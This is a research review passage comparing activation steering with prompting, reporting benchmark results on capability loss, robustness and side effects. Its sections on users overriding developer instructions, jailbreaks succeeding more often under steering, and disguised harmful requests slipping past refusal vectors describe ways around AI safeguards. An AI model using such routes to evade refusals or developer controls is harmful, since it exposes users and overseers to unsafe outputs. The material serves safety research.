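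*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steered model could still answer hard questions, which *AxBench* did not. It used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a request such as "be funny", generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and optimises the values those features are set to. The paper tried 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had the models reason before answering. A judge model scored behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

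| | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Accuracy was lower with Auto Steer than with a prompt, at 46% versus 66% on the smaller Llama model and 73% versus 87% on the larger one. The loss from steering varied widely between behaviours. Steering the 8B model to be educational lowered accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of random guessing, while steering it to be persuasive left accuracy at 61.4%. Replies without the required answer tag counted as wrong, so some of the loss may come from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge.

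These results favour prompting less than they seem to, because the prompts changed the behaviour much less than Auto Steer did. Prompting raised the behaviour score by 0.20 on the 8B model and 0.02 on the 70B model, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for Auto Steer. Sprejer and colleagues also tested only one steering method, at the vendor's default strength, on one multiple-choice benchmark and one model family. A weaker setting might have matched the prompts' small effect on behaviour with much smaller side effects.

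### SteerScope's curves

SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids the problem of single settings by testing every method with an adjustable strength at several strengths. It covers 19 activation steering methods, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning, all on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task is again to work an assigned concept into replies, and most methods are tested on 500 concepts.

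Of its 15 metrics, one measures the target effect and eleven measure side effects. The other three concern transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. The side-effect metrics are relevance, fluency, MMLU, easy mathematics problems, language understanding, precise instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, jailbreak success and false refusals. The composite side effect is the average loss over all eleven:

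composite = (1/11) Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / range

The sign is reversed for metrics where lower is better, so a composite of 0.10 means the scores worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

The main baseline was a short prompt that another language model wrote for each concept. Any activation steering method that had more effect than this prompt, at any strength, also had a higher composite. To check whether this result depends on weighting the eleven metrics equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, the prompt remained unbeaten in at least 99.8% of draws on both models. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

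The table shows gains in concept score and losses in relevance for English requests, both on the 0-to-2 scale. Each method is shown at the setting with its best *AxBench* score. The results cover 50 concepts, except for full fine-tuning, which covers 13 on the smaller model and 15 on the larger.

| Method | Effect, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Effect, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
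| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.24 | 0.91 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Raw SAE direction | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Changing the weights did not avoid the trade-off. On the 9B model, LoRA and full fine-tuning had less effect than the model-written prompt and reduced relevance more. On the 2B model, they had more effect than the prompt but reduced relevance roughly three and six times as much, respectively.

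Methods that train the intervention generally did better than those that compute a direction from recorded activations. For each point of effect, the difference of means lost about 0.8 points of relevance on both models, while A-PSR and LoReFT lost between 0.14 and 0.37. The difference of means did badly even though it steered weakly, which usually improves this ratio. Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it gives the method feedback on the behaviour it produces.

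### A vector that imitates a prompt

A-PSR was the most serious challenger to prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte designed it to reproduce what an instruction does to the activations. At every layer, it computes

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

where z is the steering vector and the ReLU term sets a separate strength for each token, which can be zero. Training adjusts w, b and z until the steered activations match those of the same model under a prompt. It uses only replies in which the prompt worked, so A-PSR can in principle do better than the prompts it imitates.

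A-PSR beat prompting on *AxBench*, scoring 0.871 to 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the 9B model. But in SteerScope, A-PSR had composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 at its best *AxBench* settings. Relevance and fluency, the only side effects included in the *AxBench* score, seem to account for less than a quarter of the composite on the 2B model and about a tenth on the 9B model. The other nine metrics must have worsened by an average of roughly 10% and 13% of their ranges.

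A-PSR also needs training examples. With 24 per concept instead of 144, it improved the *AxBench* score by 0.63 and 0.91, less than the 0.79 and 1.06 from the prompt.

SteerScope's design may still favour prompts somewhat. Yang and colleagues measured the target effect on open-ended requests but most side effects on separate tests. A model prompted to mention weddings can ignore that instruction when choosing between options A and B, whereas a constant vector also acts on that choice. Part of the prompt's advantage may therefore come from its weaker effect on the test questions. Most developers would welcome this, but it means the methods are matched for effect only on the open-ended requests.

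### What a prompt may not provide

Jørgensen and Hansen's better-labelled SAE features still scored below prompting on *AxBench*. They object that prompting is an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the question is how well SAE features represent concepts, but it doesn't help a developer choose a tool, as Jørgensen and Hansen largely concede.

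A more practical defence of steering is that developers can adjust its strength continuously, which they can't do with an instruction. Yang and colleagues accept this as a reason to keep using steering. At low strengths, some vectors even improved scores on unrelated tests. But continuous control doesn't change the trade-off, since every setting stronger than the model-written prompt also had a higher composite. Prompts can be adjusted too, though only coarsely. On the 9B model, replacing the model-written prompt with a fixed one that demanded the concept "even if it is not related to the question" raised the effect from 1.08 to 1.45.

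That result also weakens the claim that steering can produce effects that prompts cannot. At the settings in the table, no activation steering method had a larger effect on the 9B model than the fixed prompt. On the 2B model, A-PSR and LoReFT had much larger effects than both prompts. A-PSR also had nearly the same effect as the fixed prompt on the 9B model and reduced relevance less than half as much, though it reduced fluency more. So whether steering beats prompting can depend on which prompt a developer would otherwise use.

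Steering compares better with prompting on traits that chat models normally resist. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared simple steering vectors with prompts for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For hallucination, steering raised the trait score more than 60 points above prompting. On average, steering was slightly ahead for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and misaligned behaviour (71.3 against 69.4). It was far behind for imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires knowledge that a vector does not supply. Steering's higher trait scores also came with less coherent text, as coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompts.

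Heyman and Vandeputte made a fairer comparison by adjusting A-PSR's strength until its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. The scores below are averages for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Model | Prompt | A-PSR at the same coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 83.9 |

This is the defenders' best evidence, but only the Qwen result shows a sizeable gain, and coherence is the only side effect compared. Vectors that make a model more evil are useful for preventative steering and for testing safeguards, though few developers want the evil behavior itself.

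A developer can also combine steering with prompting. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, four models followed formatting instructions between 62% and 86% of the time with a prompt alone. Adding a single-layer version of their steering method raised this to between 83% and 93%, while coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. In the Auto Steer experiment, adding a prompt to the steered 8B model increased both its behaviour score and its accuracy, but on the 70B model the behaviour score fell. SteerScope did not test combinations.

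### When users try to override the instruction

The strongest reason to prefer steering is that a user can tell a model to ignore its instructions but cannot remove a vector by typing. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying to keep a concept out of a model's replies, comparing an instruction with a vector trained to make replies with the concept more or less likely. In the first test, the user's request called for the forbidden concept. In the second, the user told the model to disregard the developer's instruction. The scores again run from 0 to 2 and include relevance and fluency.

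| Method | Request for the concept, 12B | Request for the concept, 27B | Attempt to override, 12B | Attempt to override, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1.30 | 1.26 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Steering vector | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The instruction worked better than the vector in the first test and much worse in the second. The two tests used different concepts, so only scores in the same column are comparable. The instruction's score under attack also fell as models grew, which Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute to larger models also being better at following the attacker's instructions. Placing the developer's instruction after the user's message made it even weaker against this attack. The same placement helped against an attack that fills the prompt with examples of forbidden replies, where the instruction matched the vector on the 12B model. However, this placement can leak the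 instruction to the user.

A vector that resists this kind of attack can still be unsafe in other ways. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that ordinary contrastive vectors change how often jailbreaks succeed, more so in larger models, and increase false refusals. Still, where users have a reason to attack the instruction, a developer may sensibly accept some capability loss for an intervention that resists such attacks.

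### The methods missing from the comparison

SteerScope's conclusion applies only indirectly to most of the methods designed to limit side effects. Yang and colleagues tested 19 steering methods and catalogued others, but they did not include SAE-Targeted Steering, KL-then-steer, null-space maps, SKOP, COAST or FishBack. The most similar method they tested is Spherical Steering, which, like COAST, rotates activations without changing their length. It raised the concept score by only 0.08 on the 2B model and 0.03 on the 9B model, so the results don't show how much damage a rotation does when it is strong enough to be useful.

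The omission could matter because SKOP removed most of the capability loss from ordinary query steering with almost no change in the steering effect, and a similar reduction might be enough for A-PSR to outperform the prompt. But SKOP projects vectors that act inside attention heads, while A-PSR changes the residual stream at every layer, so nobody knows whether A-PSR would benefit in the same way.

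Reducing side effects may also not be enough for steering to beat prompting. In SteerScope, the difference-of-means vector had less than half the prompt's effect. A method that reduces such a vector's side effects lets a developer use it at greater strength, but the effect may not keep growing. In *AxBench*, the concept score at the earlier layers eventually fell as strength increased.

Settling the question would require adding these methods to SteerScope and applying them to trained vectors as well as difference-of-means vectors. The methods should be compared with several prompts, from mild to blunt, used alone and combined with steering. For each prompt, the test should measure how much capability the model loses when a steering method is just strong enough to match the prompt's effect. Effect and loss should be measured on the same replies, as they were in the Auto Steer experiment.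 Otherwise, a gate that switches steering off for anything resembling an exam question could get an excellent composite score without making the steering itself less harmful.

The targets should include behaviours that users try to override, because KL-then-steer and null-space maps were built largely to resist jailbreaks, and getting a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't test that. The layer should also be chosen separately for each method. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% through the 9B model. In its own tests, FishBack had lost most of its advantage by about three-quarters of the way through the larger models.

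Prompting may have a greater advantage over steering in larger models. In tests by Wu, Yu and colleagues, the prompt and their trained vector each scored roughly 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-3-27B, the prompt scored 1.55 and the vector 1.27. The concepts and the permitted reply length also changed between those tests, so the widening gap is only suggestive, but it gives no reason to expect steering to catch up as models improve.

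## Whether preservation extends beyond the inputs that were protected

Developers who choose steering over prompting usually check its side effects on a few benchmarks first. The steering methods also depend on a sample of inputs, such as the retain set used to compute a penalty or the prompts used to find a null space. Users will send requests that resemble neither the benchmarks nor the sample. Three studies from 2026 tested how well steering performs in such cases, mostly with simple vectors.

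### Choosing a strength within a capability budget

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose settings for contrastive activation addition (CAA) under capability budgets that limited the loss of accuracy to 1, 3 or 5 points, then tested those settings on questions that had not been used to choose them. The models were the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Raj steered each behaviour up and down in each model, which gives 56 cases per budget.

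Each case went through the same steps:

1. Build a difference-of-means vector at every layer.
2. Pick the layer where the vector moves the behaviour most, without looking at any capability test.
3. At that layer, try strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and measure accuracy on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag.
4. Rule out every strength that might exceed the budget on any of the three tests. Of the rest, keep the one with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if none helps.
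5. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on new behaviour questions and on new questions from the same three benchmarks.

Freezing matters because a developer who adjusts the setting until it passes the final test has turned that test into calibration data.

In step 4, a strength α stays in the running only if

L_k(α) ≥ −ε for every benchmark k

where ε is the budget and L_k is the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy. Raj calculates the bound by resampling the questions 10,000 times, always keeping the steered and unsteered answers to a question together. Suppose steering changes the result on 90 of 1,500 questions, making 45 wrong answers right and 45 right answers wrong. Accuracy has not changed, but the lower bound is a little over one point below zero. This setting satisfies a 3-point budget and fails a 1-point budget, even though it did no measurable harm.

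To pass the final test, a setting had to meet the same condition on the new benchmark questions and have a behavioural effect with a lower bound above zero.

| Budget | Cases that allowed any steering | Passed the held-out tests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With a budget of 1 point, the rule allowed no steering in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the 24 settings that did steer, 23 kept their effect on the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the budget. With a budget of 3 points, 48 of 55 settings kept their effect and 44 stayed within the budget. The target effect averaged 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones.

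Many of the failures at 1 point are probably statistical, though they look alarming because new questions from the same benchmark are about the easiest test of generalisation. The rule picks the strongest setting that fits the budget, so the chosen settings tend to be near the limit, and slightly worse luck on the new questions is enough to push them over it. A failure means only that the data could not rule out a loss larger than the budget. Raj accepts that conservative bounds may explain part of the low pass rate at 1 point. The same selection effect may explain why relaxing the budget from 3 to 5 points helped so little, since a looser budget also allows stronger settings.

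The results differed between models in no obvious pattern. Mistral had its highest pass rate at 1 point, where four of its five settings passed, and its lowest at 3 points, where eight of 14 passed. None of Llama 2's three settings passed at 1 point.

Raj also tested random vectors, scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts as the steering vectors. The random vectors had almost no effect on the target behaviours, so disrupting the models that much is not enough to steer them.

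### Losses outside the budget

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two measures the budget did not cover. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%.

The GSM8K figure is uncertain. The test used only 64 questions, each worth 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 drops were large enough for their confidence intervals to exclude zero. Averaging over 56 cases removes some of the noise, but every case used the same 64 questions, which could be unusually sensitive. The average also includes 11 settings that had already exceeded the budget on the new benchmark questions, which a careful developer would have dropped. But in all four models, losses tended to be larger when steering was stronger relative to the size of the model's activations, and chance alone is unlikely to produce that pattern. The perplexity measurement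 is more reliable, with about 33,000 tokens per model, and it followed steering strength more closely (rank correlation 0.82, compared with 0.57 for GSM8K).

None of the three protected benchmarks requires the model to write anything, which may explain why GSM8K suffered more.

A worse problem appeared in longer replies. Raj gave the steered models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. Llama 3.1 failed to finish seven of its 24 replies within 4,096 tokens when steered away from refusal, and five of 24 when steered towards hallucination. The other models finished every reply. Both of the Llama settings had met the 3-point budget when Raj selected them, but no multiple-choice test could have detected this fault.

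The target effect did not always persist when the format changed either. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 2.77 when steered up and 1.35 when steered down. Steering towards refusal did not raise the refusal score (2.51, compared with 2.62 without steering). Steering hallucination in either direction raised its score from 1.86 to about 2.08, so trying to reduce it had the opposite effect.

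The choice of layer may have made side effects worse. In a separate experiment, Raj steered one behaviour at a time with a fixed relative strength and measured the other six. The average change in the other behaviours peaked at 0.036 about 42% of the way through the models, and was between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths tested. In the two Llama models and Mistral, 15 of the 21 chosen layers were at that depth. Choosing a layer only for its effect on the target seems to favour layers where steering also changes other behaviours more. Searching layers and strengths together, with the budget applied to both, might find better settings, but Raj did not try this.

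### Three kinds of specificity

GSM8K and open-ended replies are unrelated to most of the target behaviours. A vector can also damage something closely related to its target, and Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, designed their tests around this. They distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means preserving behaviour that is closely related to the target but should stay as it is. Robustness specificity means preserving that related behaviour when the inputs change, for example under attack. They applied the framework to two tasks:

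| | Fewer needless refusals | Answers that follow a supplied passage |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Answer harmless requests that sound dangerous | Believe the passage when it contradicts the model's memory |
| General | Fluency, MMLU, GSM8K | Fluency, MMLU, GSM8K |
| Control | Refuse harmful requests | Answer from memory when there is no passage |
| Robustness | Refuse harmful requests that an attacker has disguised | Answer correctly when the passage is a distraction |

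The comparison covers five methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three add a vector to the model's activations: a difference of means, the weights of a linear classifier, or a vector trained to make the desired replies more likely. The fourth is ReFT-r1, the best steering vector in *AxBench*. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, takes the direction for needless refusals, removes most of what it shares with the direction for genuine refusals, and projects the remainder out of the activations.

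The first four methods came in two versions. For the refusal task, the unconstrained version learned only from harmless requests. The constrained version also learned from harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the vector would preserve the refusals. Partial orthogonalisation has such a constraint built in. Goyal and Daumé chose steering strengths that maximised how far compliance with harmless-sounding requests exceeded compliance with harmful ones.

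The table shows the constrained methods' safety scores, where 100 means no harmful replies. The changes are given in points, as a range across all five methods.

| Model | Harmful requests, unsteered | Change | Disguised requests, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
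| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Most methods preserved control specificity, though a few made the Llama models noticeably less safe. Every method reduced robustness on every model. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* similarly reports that MMLU and factual recall scores mostly stayed within five points of normal, while jailbreaks succeeded more often.

General specificity also held by Goyal and Daumé's standard, which counts only statistically significant losses. The only such losses on MMLU and GSM8K came from the trained vector on Qwen, at 29 and 17 points. With 500 questions, drops of 7 and 8 points in Llama's MMLU score were not significant. Raj's rule instead requires evidence that the loss is within budget, and it would have rejected both Llama settings under any of the three budgets. This difference explains some of the apparent disagreement between the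 two studies about capability.

The constraint made almost no difference to robustness for the difference of means, the classifier and ReFT-r1. Safety on disguised requests fell by an average of 17 points with or without it. For the trained vector, the constraint roughly halved the drop in safety, but the vector also steered less. On a harder set of harmless-sounding requests, the unconstrained trained vector raised compliance by about 30 points on all three models, while the constrained version left it almost unchanged on two and lowered it by 21 points on the third.

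The passage task gave a similar result. Without a passage, accuracy changed by between −7 and +5 points. With a distracting passage, it fell from 46% to between 21% and 25% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 25% to between 1% and 8% on Qwen. It is debatable whether this drop is a side effect, because the vector makes the model rely on passages. The constrained examples covered only prompts without a passage, so none of them marked a passage as irrelevant.

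Goyal and Daumé offer a comparable explanation for refusals. When they plotted activations along the two main directions of variation, disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes the model comply with harmless-looking requests would then also make it comply with the disguised ones. The plot is weak evidence because the requests could still be easy to separate along some of the thousands of other directions, but the explanation does account for why the model mostly stayed safe on ordinary harmful requests.

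### Changing the prompt while keeping the task

Attackers aside, ordinary users phrase the same question in many ways. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, chose one strength for each method and model on calibration data and kept it fixed while they changed the prompts. The benchmark sets three requirements:

- On ordinary prompts, steering must produce a large and consistent enough effect.
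- It must cost no more than 2 points on general tests of knowledge, reading and language.
- Under every change of conditions, the score for the target behaviour must stay at or above 80% of its value on ordinary prompts.

The changes include assigning the model a role, relabelling the answer options, translating the question into Chinese, and encoding the question. Another change leaves the prompts as they are and builds the vector from a tenth of the examples.

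For refusal, Ding and colleagues report results on all three requirements for CAA and ITI, a method that steers along a classifier's direction, on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. No combination of method and model met the first requirement. On all four models, CAA stayed within the capability limit and ITI exceeded it, losing 5 to 11 points. Only CAA on Gemma-7B met the third requirement.

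However, the third requirement is a poor measure of robustness. On encoded questions, the steered models scored between 46% and 51%, about what guessing between two options would give. They probably couldn't read the questions, and without an unsteered score on the same questions, we can't tell whether steering contributed. Without the encoded questions, seven of the eight combinations meet the requirement. CAA on Gemma-7B passed even with them included because its score was already low, so a fall from 58% to 48% still left it at 83% of the original. The 80% threshold can also be too lenient. CAA raised the refusal score of Llama-2-7B from 65% to 77%, so the score could fall to 62%, lower than without steering, and still pass.

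*FaithSteer-BENCH* also measures capability only on ordinary prompts, so it tests whether the target effect survives rewording, but not whether capability does. SteerScope comes closer to testing this. Yang and colleagues found that with prompts in other languages, the target effect often held while relevance and fluency fell further.

### Would broader calibration data solve the problem?

These losses occurred on kinds of inputs that nobody had included in the data, so a developer could respond by adding them. If a budget on MMLU does not protect GSM8K, the developer can add GSM8K to the budget. If attacks get past a refusal vector, the developer can include attacks among the examples.

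The benefit of broader data depends on how the method uses it. Raj's procedure uses capability data only to set the steering strength. More questions from the same tests would narrow the confidence intervals and could allow stronger steering, but new kinds of test can only rule settings out. Small tests can also rule out harmless settings. If steering changed a fifth of GSM8K answers without lowering accuracy, a 64-question test would put the lower bound on the accuracy change about 10 points below zero, and it would take several hundred questions to show that the setting met a 3-point budget. Raj's results therefore suggest that broader data would make CAA safer mainly by reducing the steering strength.

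Methods that use the data to change the vector's direction can do better, and SKOP provides the best evidence. Its calibration prompts included GSM8K questions but none from ARC, HellaSwag or IFBench. Compared with ordinary query steering, SKOP removed 84% of the loss on GSM8K and about 90% on the other three, so its protection extended beyond the calibration datasets. It also extended to power-seeking prompts, which were not in the calibration set. On these, SKOP reduced the share of cases with a large diversion of attention from 29% to 13%, compared with 31% to 10% on the calibration prompts. Luo and colleagues also report that a much smaller and narrower calibration set is enough. However, the calibration prompts did include everyday reasoning and instruction-following, so HellaSwag and IFBench did not test entirely new kinds of input.

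The evidence on attacks is mixed. When Goyal and Daumé constrained their methods with plain harmful requests, this did not protect against disguised ones. They did not test adding disguised requests, but argue that doing so may not generalise to new attacks. Li and Kasneci included attacks when they trained their corrections, and the benefit held on average over a mix of familiar and new attacks. But their objective did not protect arithmetic, and the corrected vectors lowered GSM8K scores about as much as the original vectors.

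Broader data therefore helps with the risks a developer thinks to include and, for some methods, with similar ones. It would have revealed Llama 3.1's endless replies only if someone had thought to let the model write at length.

### What carries over to newer methods

Raj tested older vectors without any mechanism to limit side effects, as did Ding and colleagues. Methods that have such a mechanism probably cause smaller losses, since SKOP lost much less capability than CAA in Luo and colleagues' tests. Multi-step reasoning still seems more vulnerable than other capabilities under these methods, since SKOP's loss on GSM8K was more than three times its average loss on the other three tests. None of the three studies used a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

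Newer methods probably also weaken resistance to attacks, at least when they are used to reduce refusals. Projections and cost matrices are designed to keep the target effect and reduce all other effects. If the model can't distinguish a disguised harmful request from a harmless one, then complying with it is the target effect, and a vector with fewer side effects will still produce it. Partial orthogonalisation is the nearest thing to a test of this. It lowered safety on disguised requests by an average of 14 points, compared with 19 for the constrained difference of means, so most of the loss remained.

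Methods that steer towards refusal have the reverse problem. Null-space maps and activation-based gates must detect a harmful request before acting on it, and KL-then-steer works only if jailbreaks look different from ordinary chat. Goyal and Daumé's plots suggest that the difference can be small. A gate that uses a separate safety model, like one of Stickland and colleagues', does not depend on the steered model's activations, so it may be less affected.

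Using a larger model does not remove the dependence on where ordinary inputs fall, since the target gate that Herbster and colleagues tested misfired on ordinary questions in a 70-billion-parameter model.
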